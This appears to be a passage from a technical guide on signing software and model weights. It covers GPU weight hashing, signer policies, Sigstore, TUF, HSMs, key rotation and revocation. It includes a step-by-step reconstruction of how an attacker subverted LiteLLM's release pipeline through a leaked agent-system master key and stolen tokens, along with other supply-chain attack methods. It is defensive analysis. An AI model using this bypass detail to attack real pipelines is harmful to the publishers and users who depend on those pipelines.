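After the main processor checks the weights, it must copy them to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara describe this transfer as another gap, because an attacker with access to GPU memory or the connection to it could alter the weights. Some servers load weights from disk straight into GPU memory to save time, so a program on the main processor never handles the data and cannot hash it.

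*Sentry*, an academic project unrelated to the security company that reported the PCC flaw, hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory. Standard SHA-256 must process its input in order, so it runs inefficiently on a GPU. *Sentry* instead divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes them in parallel on thousands of GPU threads, and combines the results in a hash tree.

PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so the program also has to find them before hashing them. One version first copies the layers into a continuous block, which doubles the memory the model takes up. A better version uses a table of addresses to hash each layer where it is. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, the table version needed 54 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for the copying version.

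The table version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor. The highest figure was for SHA-3, a newer hash function. Most processors have special instructions for SHA-256, which the model-signing program normally uses, but not for SHA-3. On the main test GPU, the speedup for SHA-256 ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all versions and models. An A100, a data center GPU, reached 52.4 times with GPT2-XL.

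GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, was 8.6 gigabytes, and the main processor hashed it in no more than 26 seconds. Using the GPU could save substantial time on a model of several hundred gigabytes, but the researchers did not test one. The main processor also hashed everything in sequence, and dividing the work among its 64 cores would probably have reduced the GPU's advantage.

The GPU computes the root of a hash tree, which differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file. The publisher must sign a hash calculated with the same tree, so users could not check an existing OpenSSF signature this way without changes. The method also covers only the weights, not the model's other files.

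Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose a similar system for models of more than 100 gigabytes. They estimate that a GPU would cut the time for checking such a model from minutes to seconds, but this is not a benchmark result. By their figures, the connection between the main processor and the GPU carries 32 gigabytes a second, so just copying 100 gigabytes would take about three seconds.

The sample code for loading a PyTorch model brings back the original problem because it opens the model file twice. It first reads the file to hash its contents on the GPU, then opens it again to load the model. An attacker who replaced the file between the two steps would get the new version loaded, even though the GPU had done the hashing. To close this gap, the program must use the same copy in GPU memory for both the hash and the model.

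Even then, the server's own software controls the GPU and reports whether the check passed. The Intel researchers want to put the check and the model inside one hardware-isolated area that covers both the processor and the GPU, and to include the check's result in an attestation report. Their design depends on TDX Connect, which extends Intel's isolation technology to other devices. In 2025 they described TDX Connect as a future capability.

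## Deciding whose signature to accept

A server can hash every byte of a model correctly and still load a malicious one if it accepts the wrong signer's signature. Anyone can make a valid signature with their own key. *Santa's signatures part 1* (Moore, 2021) compares this to signing a holiday card as "Santa Claus", which anyone can do.

Requiring every file to have a valid signature, no matter whose, keeps out very few attackers. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, it would keep out none. The registry signs every release with its own key, as Santos-Grueiro (2026) notes in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, so malicious uploads get valid signatures too.

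### A policy that names signers

A machine needs a policy that lists who may sign each component. The company with the inference server might use this one:

| Component | Signer the machines accept |
|---|---|
| GPU driver | The GPU manufacturer's release key |
| Inference server | The company's build pipeline |
| Original model weights | The model developer's release identity |
| Quantized model | The company's conversion machine |
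| Prompts and tool descriptions | Two named members of the agent team |

Under this policy, the machines would reject a tool description signed by the GPU manufacturer, even if the signature was genuine. A thief who stole the manufacturer's key could tamper with drivers but not with prompts.

A policy has to name the exact identities whose signatures it accepts. Many build pipelines run on GitHub, and a policy that accepts any GitHub identity accepts anyone with a free account. If a company's GitHub account is called "acme", a rule that accepts every name beginning with "acme" would also accept "acme-models", which an attacker could register. Besides the identity and login provider, Sigstore tells users to specify which Sigstore service they expect, because anyone can run one.

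If the policy names a build process, the machine should also check what the process built. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* recommends comparing the build's type and inputs with expected values and rejecting the file if the record contains inputs the verifier doesn't recognize.

Users have to learn the correct signer's name from a place the attacker cannot edit. The Python Software Foundation publishes a table of signed Python releases with each release manager's email address and login provider. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* gives this table as an example for other projects.

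### Certificates from an authority

A certificate authority lets a machine identify a publisher whose key it does not already have. Microsoft has used this approach for Windows programs since it announced its signing system, Authenticode, in 1996. Windows comes with the root certificates of authorities that Microsoft accepts. An authority usually certifies an intermediate key with its root key, then certifies publishers with the intermediate key.

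Windows checks a program by following this chain upward. It verifies the program's signature with the publisher's key, the publisher's certificate with the intermediate key, and the intermediate certificate with the root key it already has. It also checks that each certificate is used only for purposes it permits, since a publisher's certificate should not be able to issue other certificates.

Relying on certificate authorities is risky because any accepted authority can issue a certificate in any publisher's name. VeriSign once issued one in the name of Microsoft Corporation to an impostor who claimed to work there. A government could also force an authority to issue a false certificate. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that Authenticode was strictly worse than trusting a publisher's key directly, because an attacker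 had more keys to choose from. A company can reduce this risk for its own components by accepting certificates only from an authority it runs.

### A public key stored in advance

With a pinned key, the machine already holds the publisher's public key, so it doesn't need an authority to vouch for that key. Debian installations, for example, come with the project's public keys and use them to check a signed index of packages.

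When machines are set to trust a particular signing key, an impostor cannot gain their trust by fooling a certificate authority, but anyone who steals the key can sign any file the machines would accept under it. Replacing the key is also awkward. After an intruder broke into Fedora's signing server in 2008, the project sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have obtained.

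Honest publishers also change their signing keys. Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires a signature on every file. In three samples of packages, Santos-Grueiro found 57 cases where a package had a new signing key with no routine explanation, such as a separate maintenance version. Thirty of these cases were in Apache Software Foundation projects, which publish lists of their signing keys, and those lists contained 29 of the new keys. The 27 cases outside Apache projects remained unexplained, because a signature of this kind identifies only the key.

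### Keyless signing, step by step

Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes what happens behind the login when someone signs a file without a stored key:

1. A developer logs in through a provider such as Google, or a build service such as GitHub Actions vouches for an automated job. The provider issues a token, a short signed statement of who is asking.
2. The signing program creates a temporary key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
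3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the identity for about ten minutes. It also records the certificate in a public log.
4. The program signs the file and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures. Rekor returns a signed timestamp.
5. The program discards the private key.

To verify the file, a user's program checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and logged it. It compares the identity and login provider with the user's policy, then checks the signature. It then uses Rekor's timestamp to confirm that the file was signed before the certificate expired. A thief who recovered the temporary key an hour later could still make signatures, but their timestamps would fall after the certificate's expiry.

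Successful verification shows only that someone logged in with the expected identity and signed this file. *Security model and considerations*, from the Python package registry PyPI, describes a valid signature as proof of access to an identity. Users must decide separately whether to trust that identity.

The damage from a break-in depends on which part of the system the attacker controls:

| Part under the attacker's control | What the attacker can do |
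|---|---|
| One login account or build identity | Sign any file that users accept from that identity |
| A login provider | Sign as any of that provider's users |
| Fulcio | Sign as any user of any accepted provider |
| Rekor | Make a late signature look timely, or deny that a genuine one exists |
| Sigstore's root keys | Impersonate all of Sigstore's services |

Sigstore's logs can expose many of these attacks, but only if somebody watches them. Five people from different companies and universities hold Sigstore's root keys, according to its *Security model*. Sigstore's threat model gives the example of requiring three of five signatures to approve a change.

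### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software updates that stay safe after an attacker steals some of the keys. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

- **Root** lists the keys that machines should accept for every role.
- **Targets** lists the available files with their hashes and sizes. It can also delegate part of this job, for example by letting the model team sign only files in the models folder.
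- **Snapshot** lists the current version of every targets list.
- **Timestamp** frequently signs a short statement identifying the latest snapshot.

Each role can require signatures from several keys. Suppose the root role requires three of five, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least three are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000, and the publisher can lose two keys and still sign. The calculation fails if all five keys are kept in the same office, because one burglar could take them all.

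Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker gains by compromising each role. An attacker who controls the download server and the timestamp role can hide new updates for a limited time. Controlling only the snapshot role or only the targets role gains the attacker nothing. To distribute malicious files, the attacker must control either the root role or all three of the timestamp, snapshot and targets roles. Many publishers keep the timestamp and snapshot keys on a server so that it can sign automatically. An intruder on that server may get both, so the publisher should keep the targets keys offline.

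Separate roles have drawbacks. According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, TUF typically leaves developers to manage their own keys, which they don't have to do with keyless signing. Separate roles can also make the snapshot list large. In their 2010 prototype for PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of about 8,000 libraries its own role, and the list came to 1.5 megabytes before compression. PyPI now has more than 670,000 packages, so at the same rate the list would be about 125 megabytes, and every developer's release would change it. The current specification makes the hashes in the list optional, and leaving them out reduces its size.

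The two systems can also work together. Sigstore distributes its own public keys through TUF, and developers have proposed letting TUF delegate the signing of files to Sigstore identities instead of stored keys.

| Method | Whom users must trust | What one compromise can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | The publisher and every accepted authority | A certificate in any publisher's name |
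| Pinned key | The holder of the key | Any file that machines accept from that key |
| Keyless signing | The account holder, the login provider and Sigstore | One account's files, or everyone's if Fulcio falls |
| TUF with thresholds | Enough keyholders in each role | Nothing from one offline key; hidden updates from the timestamp key |

A company can use different methods for different components. It could pin the GPU manufacturer's key, use keyless signing for its own builds, and use TUF to distribute both.

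### Genuine signatures on the wrong file

Checking the signer does not prevent a rollback attack, in which an attacker replaces software with an older, vulnerable version. Suppose version 4 of the inference server fixes a flaw that lets attackers take over the machine by sending it a malicious request. An attacker who can write to the company's storage puts version 3 back. Version 3's signature is genuine and the policy accepts its signer, so the machine installs the flawed version again.

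The usual defense is to put a version number in the signed data and have each machine refuse any version older than the newest it has accepted. The machine must store that number where an attacker cannot lower it. For firmware, manufacturers can use a hardware counter that only goes up. Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* warns that, without such a counter or other protection, software running on a device may be able to replace its firmware with a valid older version.

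A new container in a Kubernetes cluster has no record of which versions earlier containers ran, so the operator has to store the minimum version outside the container, such as in the service's configuration.

An attacker who has stolen signing keys can also exploit version numbers. In a fast-forward attack, the attacker signs a list with a very high version number, so machines reject the publisher's genuine updates as too old. When a publisher using TUF replaces the stolen timestamp or snapshot keys, machines delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files so that they will accept lower version numbers again.

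In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending a machine the same genuine but outdated list, so the machine never receives notice of version 4. The version number does not fall, so a rollback check does not catch the attack. Expiry dates limit how long the attack can go unnoticed. If each timestamp statement lasts one day, the machine will detect within a day that it has no current one. The Update Framework cannot force an update through a connection the attacker controls, but it can stop the machine from treating its software as current. With short expiry dates, however, an outage at the publisher can look like an attack.

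A substitution attack uses a genuine file meant for another purpose. Suppose the company's release identity signs both its production model and a small test model without safety training. A policy that checks only the signer will accept the test model if an attacker puts it in the production model's folder. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, which describes Kliukovkin's design for KServe, identifies this problem and proposes checking the model's name and, where available, its version against the signed statement. It leaves open how to ensure that a model is recent. TUF also prevents this swap, because a machine looks up the hash listed for the specific file it requested.

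A signature may not show which registry supplied a file. If a publisher uploads the same Sigstore-signed package to two registries, the signatures are identical, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out. A company that uses separate registries for testing and production would need to check the source another way or sign with a different identity for each.

That property is useful when a package travels through a mirror or a company's cache, or on a disk to a network with no internet connection. The registry's login and access controls do not protect those copies. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that publishers should therefore keep signing even as registries improve their own security.

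### Learning the signer from earlier releases

A company can list the expected signers of its own components and a few models. But a typical JavaScript or Python project installs hundreds of packages, and few developers will research who should sign each one. A tool can instead record how earlier releases were signed and flag a new release that differs. This is called trust on first use, because the tool accepts the first release it receives.

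In November 2025, pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, added an optional rule of this kind. It ranks the evidence that accompanies each release and blocks a release if any earlier release had stronger evidence. The strongest evidence is a "trusted publisher", meaning that the project's registered build pipeline uploaded the release using its own identity instead of a stored password or token. Signed provenance ranks second, and no evidence ranks last. An attacker with a stolen token often uploads by hand, so the malicious release lacks the usual evidence.

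Santos-Grueiro tested the rule in September 2026 by trying to install the latest version of 1,997 packages. The rule blocked 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones. Most of the blocked packages had ordinary releases but depended on a package that the rule rejected.

The rule can help only if a package has earlier evidence. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023, 17.5% had such evidence. The 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because two large campaigns account for about half of the packages with earlier evidence. The share should grow as more projects adopt trusted publishing.

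Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, which produced 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of the releases. It would have missed the malicious 2026 releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, because the project had no earlier evidence. Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule. For 13, they could have attached provenance from a repository of their own, since the rule checks only whether provenance exists, not whose it is. For the other two, they controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a new trusted publisher. The rule also cannot catch an attacker who hijacks the project's own build pipeline.

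Checking the signer's identity would catch signatures made from the attacker's own repository, but a strict check produces too many alerts. A tool that compared the full signing identity raised alerts for 75.8% of the 165 packages with at least two keyless-signed releases. On GitHub, this identity includes the repository, the workflow file that controls the build, and the branch or tag (a label for a particular version of the source code). A project that signs each release from a new tag therefore gets a new identity every time. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced the share of packages with alerts to 13.9%.

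Santos-Grueiro suggests checking the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and comparing branches only if a project uses them for older versions. The tool must also raise an alert when a signature disappears. None of the 41 malicious releases had a keyless signature, so a tool that compared only the signatures it found would have raised no alert.

### A security fix that looks like an attack

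Version 6.3.1 of semver caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Semver is a library for comparing version numbers, and developers download it about a billion times a week. In June 2023, its maintainers released version 7.5.2 with provenance to fix a vulnerability. In July, one of them released the same fix for version 6 users as 6.3.1, but published it by hand, without provenance. Because 7.5.2 came out first, pnpm treats the missing provenance in 6.3.1 as a downgrade and reports a "possible package takeover".

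Comparing version 6 only with earlier releases of version 6 would let this fix through, but it would also help attackers. On March 31, 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular library for making web requests. One was 0.30.4, an update to an old version. The maintainers' own 0.30.3 came from the same account and also had no provenance, so this comparison would not have flagged 0.30.4. A tool could have noticed that the attacker had changed the account's email address, but the attacker could just as easily have left it unchanged.

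The registry's evidence shows how someone published a release but not whether the maintainer intended to publish it, so no setting of the rule can separate a recent hand-made fix from an attack like this one. Developers who get an alert have to look elsewhere, such as the project's source code or announcements. If they decide to allow the release, they should exempt only that exact version, because exempting all of axios to get 0.30.3 would also have allowed 0.30.4.

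Waiting before accepting a new release protects against many attacks. Half of the malicious releases were online for about three hours or less, and refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes by a day.

Maintainers can avoid the ambiguity by publishing fixes for old versions through their usual pipeline. In April 2026, the maintainers of uuid, a library for generating identifiers, released a fix for three older versions. They published one of the three releases by hand, and only that release failed pnpm's check. Five days later they republished it through the pipeline, and it passed.

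Santos-Grueiro proposes that registries let each project declare which pipelines may publish it, and refuse uploads from anywhere else. npm and the Rust registry, crates.io, already let projects refuse uploads made with a token. That setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases by attackers who had only a stolen token, but none of the 21 by attackers who had taken over an account. An attacker who controls the account could also change the declaration, so he recommends that registries delay such changes and record them publicly.

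## Storing signing keys and controlling their use

A policy that names the right signer for every component can still fail if someone else can use that signer's key. An attacker might copy the key or get the system that holds it to sign a file for them. Special hardware prevents most copying, but the second attack may still work. In October 2026, an attacker took over the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and used it to sign malware.

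### From generation to destruction

To create a new release key, the company with the inference server has to generate a number that nobody can guess. Between 2006 and 2008, a mistake in Debian's version of OpenSSL, a cryptography library, left so little randomness that a computer could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size, few enough for an attacker to list them all. Dedicated hardware can also generate weak keys. In 2017, researchers found that some Infineon security chips generated RSA primes with a recognizable pattern, and estimated that factoring a 2048-bit key from one would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

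The company then applies for a certificate by sending the authority its public key in a request signed with the private key. The signature proves that the company holds both keys. The private key never leaves the company. The company uses it for a fraction of a second per release, so the key is almost always in storage.

NIST's general guidance on key management advises against backing up ordinary signing keys, because a second copy makes it harder to prove who signed something. It allows exceptions, such as a certificate authority's key. A company usually doesn't need a backup of its release key, because it can generate and certify a new one if the old one is lost. A manufacturer that has permanently fixed a public key in a processor can't replace the matching signing key, so it needs encrypted backups in separate places.

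The same guidance suggests using a private signing key for about one to three years. Replacing it on a schedule, called rotation, limits how long a thief can use an undetected copy. It also tests whether every machine can accept a new key before an emergency requires one. When the company retires a key pair, it should erase the private key and any backups of it but keep the public key, which users still need to check older releases.

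### Hardware that signs without releasing the key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small, tamper-resistant computer that generates keys and uses them internally. It signs data with a key but, when set up properly, doesn't let anyone export the key in readable form. Companies can buy one or rent space in one from a cloud provider.

To sign the inference server, the pipeline computes the file's hash, logs in to the hardware security module and sends it the hash. The module checks that this login is allowed to use the release key, then returns a signature. An intruder on the build machine won't find the key in its memory or on its disks, because the key stays in the module.

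However, the intruder can send the module a hash of their own file. The module signs any hash sent with the pipeline's valid login, and the 32-byte hash doesn't show whether the file contains a bug fix or a backdoor.

In 2012, attackers broke into an Adobe build server that could request signatures and got valid signatures for malicious Windows tools. Adobe kept the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM) and found no evidence that anyone had extracted it.

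The module still limited the damage, because the attackers never had the key and could not keep signing after they lost access to the server. A module's log can also show what it signed. If the company has made 40 releases and the log contains 41 signatures, the extra signature needs to be investigated. This check works only if the pipeline's administrators, and anyone using their accounts, cannot edit the log.

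A signing service sits between the build job and the module. The job submits the finished file with evidence of how it was built, and the service requests a signature from the module only if that evidence meets its rules. For example, the company might require the file to come from its main source repository and pass its tests. The evidence has to come from a source the build job cannot alter, or a compromised job could submit false evidence.

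| Where the key is | What an intruder in the build job can do | Can they still sign after losing access? |
|---|---|---|
| A file or a stored build secret | Copy the key | Yes |
| An HSM that the job can call | Get any hash signed | No |
| A signing service with its own checks | Get signatures on files that pass the checks | No |
| Keyless signing | Get a certificate in the pipeline's name | No, once the temporary certificate expires |

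### Rules for publicly trusted certificates

Attackers who steal a signing key can make malware pass as genuine software. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran, used drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows accepted the drivers as genuine. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, but it is still not publicly known how the attackers obtained the keys.

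For more than a decade afterward, many companies could still keep such a key in an ordinary file. The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software makers. Since June 1, 2023, its requirements for publicly trusted code-signing certificates have included the following:

- The publisher must generate and keep the private key in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or Common Criteria EAL 4+, two standards for testing security products. A USB token, an HSM or a suitable cloud service can qualify.
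- The certificate authority must obtain evidence of this, such as a statement signed by the hardware or an auditor's report.
- An RSA key must have at least 3072 bits. The rules also allow several elliptic curves, including P-256.

On March 1, 2026, the CA/Browser Forum cut the maximum validity of a new code signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days. The shorter period limits how long someone with a stolen key can use it under one certificate, but it does little to stop an attacker who needs only one signature.

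These rules apply to certificates that Windows and similar systems accept from public authorities. They do not cover a company's private certificate authority, the keys built into firmware, or the Cosign keys that many projects use for container images. A model developer can follow the OpenSSF signing format while keeping the signing key in an unencrypted file.

NIST's 2018 white paper *Security Considerations for Code Signing* recommends strong authentication for the people who request signatures, separate roles for submitting and approving code, and a signing system isolated from other networks. It also recommends protecting keys in hardware and reviewing the logs regularly. The paper is guidance, so a publisher can obtain a certificate without following most of it.

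### Test keys, release keys and root keys

Developers sign unfinished software many times a day so that they can test it on machines that require signatures. If they use the release key, many people and programs need access to it, and customers' machines will accept every unfinished build. A separate test key solves both problems as long as production machines reject its signatures.

In July 2024, the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key from the firmware supplier AMI, a problem known as PKfail. The key's certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers were supposed to replace the key before shipping, but nothing in the process forced them to. It served as the platform key, which controls the lists of signers that UEFI Secure Boot accepts. Someone had posted the private key on GitHub, protected by a four-character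 password. On an affected computer, an attacker with administrator rights could use it to approve their own startup software.

A root key needs stricter protection than a test key because the company cannot easily replace it. The company rarely uses the root key, so it can keep the key in an offline module in a safe. Staff take the module out a few times a year to certify a new release key. If an attacker later steals the release key, the root key is unaffected and can certify a replacement.

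### Approval by two people and split keys

Many HSMs can require several people to authorize an operation, for example by inserting three of five smart cards. A pipeline can enforce a similar rule in software by requiring one engineer to start a release and another to approve it.

The benefit of requiring two people to approve a signature depends on how separately they keep their credentials, as with the threshold keys in The Update Framework. If both logins pass through the same build system, an attacker who breaks into it may get both. Approvers also need to know what they are approving, and the file's hash and exact source identify it more precisely than a button labeled "release 1.107.0".

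With threshold signing, the full key does not have to exist in any one place. The small RSA example from earlier shows how this can work. The signing key was 2753, and the signature for the hash 65 was 588. The company could split the key into 1000 and 1753, which add up to 2753, and store each share on a different person's device. Each device raises the hash to the power of its own share:

65^1000 mod 3233 = 1084

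65^1753 mod 3233 = 263

Multiplying the results gives 1084 × 263 mod 3233 = 588, the ordinary signature. This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Machines can verify the signature with the usual public key and their existing software. In a real system, the split is random, so neither share reveals the key.

This version stops working if the company loses one device. To let any three of five devices sign, the company can make each share a point on a parabola whose height at zero is the key. Three points are enough to calculate the parabola, and so the key, but two are consistent with every possible key. Threshold signing schemes do the equivalent calculation on the partial signatures, so they never reassemble the key.

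In 2024, the Internet Research Task Force published FROST, a threshold scheme whose signatures ordinary Ed25519 software can verify. But the December 2026 warnings make Ed25519 a poor choice for a new key. A company that wants to use ML-DSA can require separate signatures from several people, as The Update Framework does, but every machine must then check and count them.

None of this helps if the devices sign whatever the pipeline sends them. At least one approver has to examine the release using information that an attacker in the pipeline does not control.

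### How an attacker released LiteLLM 1.107.0

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after an attack in March 2026. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a compromised scanning tool copied a PyPI publishing token out of a build job. The attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*).

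LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, then described a new pipeline in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. The project moved releases into a separate repository and began signing container images with a stored Cosign key. It also adopted trusted publishing, so its pipeline no longer needed a stored PyPI token. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, recommended trusted publishing because it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is fair for the theft of a publishing token, but PyPI will still accept a malicious upload if it comes from the registered pipeline.

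*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a different secret, the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the key in a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, which still worked 136 days later.

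On October 10, the attacker used it to enter the agent system and found a GitHub access token there. The agents needed a token to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organization, so the attacker now had owner-level control of every repository.

The attacker used that control to add build jobs that collected other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who maintained the project. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates this activity to 10:11 and 10:12 p.m. UTC that evening. They deleted the records of both jobs within minutes.

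On October 21, they tried to make the release pipeline fetch its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". They first tried to get the change approved through normal review. That failed because the release repository tightly restricted approvals, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions.

The pipeline still needed someone to start and approve a release. LiteLLM normally requires approval from a special account locked to a physical device in its office. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to release a version together. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The malicious version reached PyPI at 11:39 a.m. UTC, about 90 minutes after the changes to the pipeline began.

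| Control | How the attacker got past it |
|---|---|
| Revoking exposed keys | Staff missed the master key |
| Two-factor login | GitHub had issued the token after the owner completed that step |
| Restricted approvals in the release repository | The owner's token disabled them |
| Approval by a second person | A second stolen token supplied it |
| Trusted publishing | The upload came from the registered pipeline |
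| Signing | The pipeline signed what it had built |

On the first day, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls" (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The later account does not support calling the controls independent, because the owner's token either controlled the other protections or gave access to the credentials needed to pass them.

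Relaxing the approval rule was a mistake, but it probably did not change the outcome. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that an attacker with the owner's token could have weakened or removed the rule. They think the attacker used separate engineers' tokens to attract less attention in the logs. The office device protected a GitHub setting that the organization's owner could change.

It would have been safer to keep the signing key in a module that required approval from the office device before each signature. An attacker with the owner's token could then have changed the pipeline but not signed anything. The attacker could still have published an unsigned version, and Python's installer does not require LiteLLM's signature. To keep that version from users, PyPI would also have had to require an approval that nobody could grant through GitHub.

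### What a signature check would have shown

LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. The statement does not specify which files were signed, but LiteLLM's other documents make this fairly clear for container images.

LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* says the project has signed every image it publishes on GitHub's container registry since version 1.83.0. The malicious images appeared on that registry. The guide also tells users to trust the old signing key only on images published before 1.107.0. A user who checked the malicious image with Cosign and LiteLLM's published key would therefore almost certainly have seen the check pass, because the signature was genuine and came from the expected signer.

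An image signature does not cover the separate Python package on PyPI. In March, Dholakia had said LiteLLM still planned to add signed build provenance. If the October package did carry a signed statement of its origin, the statement would have named LiteLLM's real release pipeline, so a check of the signer's identity would also have passed.

Comparing the package with its public source would have revealed the problem. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, did this after the attack. The source archive on PyPI contained an extra build instruction to include a folder called "cook". Neither the instruction nor the folder appeared in any public commit. The instruction was the only visible trace in the archive because the folder itself was missing, but the finished packages contained the malicious files.

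An automatic comparison would have needed some tuning. The archive did not match the version's tag, which pointed to a commit labeled 1.108.0. The closest match was a later commit, from which the archive differed by edits to five files. Four of those edits also appear in legitimate LiteLLM releases, so a tool that rejected archives for any difference would have rejected those releases too.

The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the user never loaded LiteLLM. It stole passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that LiteLLM servers use to call AI providers. Martin cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Park (2026) points out in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* that this figure includes automated copies by mirrors and build systems, so it is not a count of infected machines. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which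 AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could reach.

### Stored keys or keyless signing

After the attack, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key, and on November 15 it stopped using a stored key altogether. Each release now gets a short-lived Sigstore certificate that names the workflow file and branch in LiteLLM's release repository.

This removes a secret that an intruder could copy, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker had altered the genuine release pipeline. If they made the change on the main branch, the certificate would have carried the same identity that LiteLLM now tells users to expect, because that identity does not include the repository from which the workflow fetches its source code.

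An HSM has the same weakness when a pipeline can call it freely. The two methods differ more in how much work they create and who can check the result. With keyless signing, the publisher doesn't have to buy hardware or back up and rotate a key. Each signature is also recorded in a public log that the publisher doesn't control. The LiteLLM attacker deleted the pipeline's own records about 14 minutes after publishing, but could not have erased an entry in such a log.

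In exchange, the publisher depends on a login provider and on Sigstore, and machines need software that can check the certificates. Google's Binary Authorization, a service that checks container images before they run, verifies signatures against a fixed public key, so it cannot check LiteLLM's new signatures. According to the guide, customers should use other tools. Firmware is a harder case because the program that checks signatures may be very small, offline and in use for ten years.

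Keyless signing suits packages, containers and models that an automated pipeline releases often. For firmware and root keys, a long-lived key stored in hardware is better, because people sign with it rarely enough to approve each signature by hand. With either method, the company also has to limit who can change the pipeline. An agent that proposes code changes needs a token that lets it propose them in a few repositories, but it doesn't need any authority over releases.

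## Replacing and revoking exposed keys and certificates

If someone copies a company's signing key, the company's only remedy is to get machines to stop accepting the key. Until a machine does so, it will accept anything the thief signs as if the company had signed it.

A certificate expires automatically on a fixed date. Rotation is when the publisher switches to a new key and certificate, and revocation is when the certificate authority withdraws the old certificate before it expires.

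After a signing key is stolen, the company needs to both replace it and revoke it. A new key doesn't stop the thief as long as machines still accept the old one. If the company only revokes the old key, it has no way to sign a release that its machines will accept.

### How machines learn of a revocation

Certificate authorities announce revocations in two ways. A certificate revocation list is a signed file containing the serial numbers of revoked certificates, the date each was revoked, and sometimes the reason. Machines download the whole list from time to time. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a machine sends the authority's server a request about one certificate and receives a signed response.

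Sometimes a machine can't reach either source of revocation information when it checks a program's signature. Industry rules told verifiers to treat the program as unsigned in that case, but Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found in *The Broken Shield* that Windows 7 and 10 ran it without a warning. This behavior, called failing soft, lets an attacker who can block a machine's connection to the authority keep a revoked certificate working. Refusing to run the program, called failing closed, would prevent this, but an outage at the authority could then stop genuine software from starting.

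The certificate authorities' revocation services were also unreliable. Kim and colleagues found 13 revocation lists that they could never download. The web address of one was for sale, so a buyer could have controlled the list. Another 19 certificates were on a revocation list, but the online status service reported them as valid. Windows checked the online service first and accepted malware signed with those certificates.

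A company can check for revoked certificates without a live connection to the certificate authority by copying the current revocation list to its servers every day and refusing to load new components if the list is more than a week old. An attacker who blocked the copying could keep the servers accepting a newly revoked certificate for a week at most, and a short outage at the authority would not stop components from loading.

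A stored key without a certificate has no revocation list, so LiteLLM had to tell users directly to trust its old Cosign key only on earlier images. Users who follow that advice need reliable evidence of when an image appeared, because someone with a stolen key can put an old version number on a new image.

### Timestamps and the choice of revocation date

Software often stays in use after its publisher's certificate has expired. To keep the signature valid, the publisher gets a trusted timestamp when signing. It sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement containing the hash and the current time. A machine can then confirm that the publisher signed the file before the certificate expired.

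Timestamps also let a certificate authority revoke a certificate from a chosen date. Machines keep accepting files with earlier timestamps and reject the rest. Someone who steals the signing key cannot get around the cutoff by changing a computer's clock, because the time comes from the timestamp authority.

Suppose the company with the inference server receives a certificate on January 2 and signs version 1 of the server on January 15. A thief copies the key on March 10 and signs malware with it on March 20. The company, unaware of the theft, signs version 2 on April 5. It discovers the theft on May 12, and the authority publishes the revocation on May 14. The thief signs another piece of malware on May 20. Every file has a trusted timestamp.

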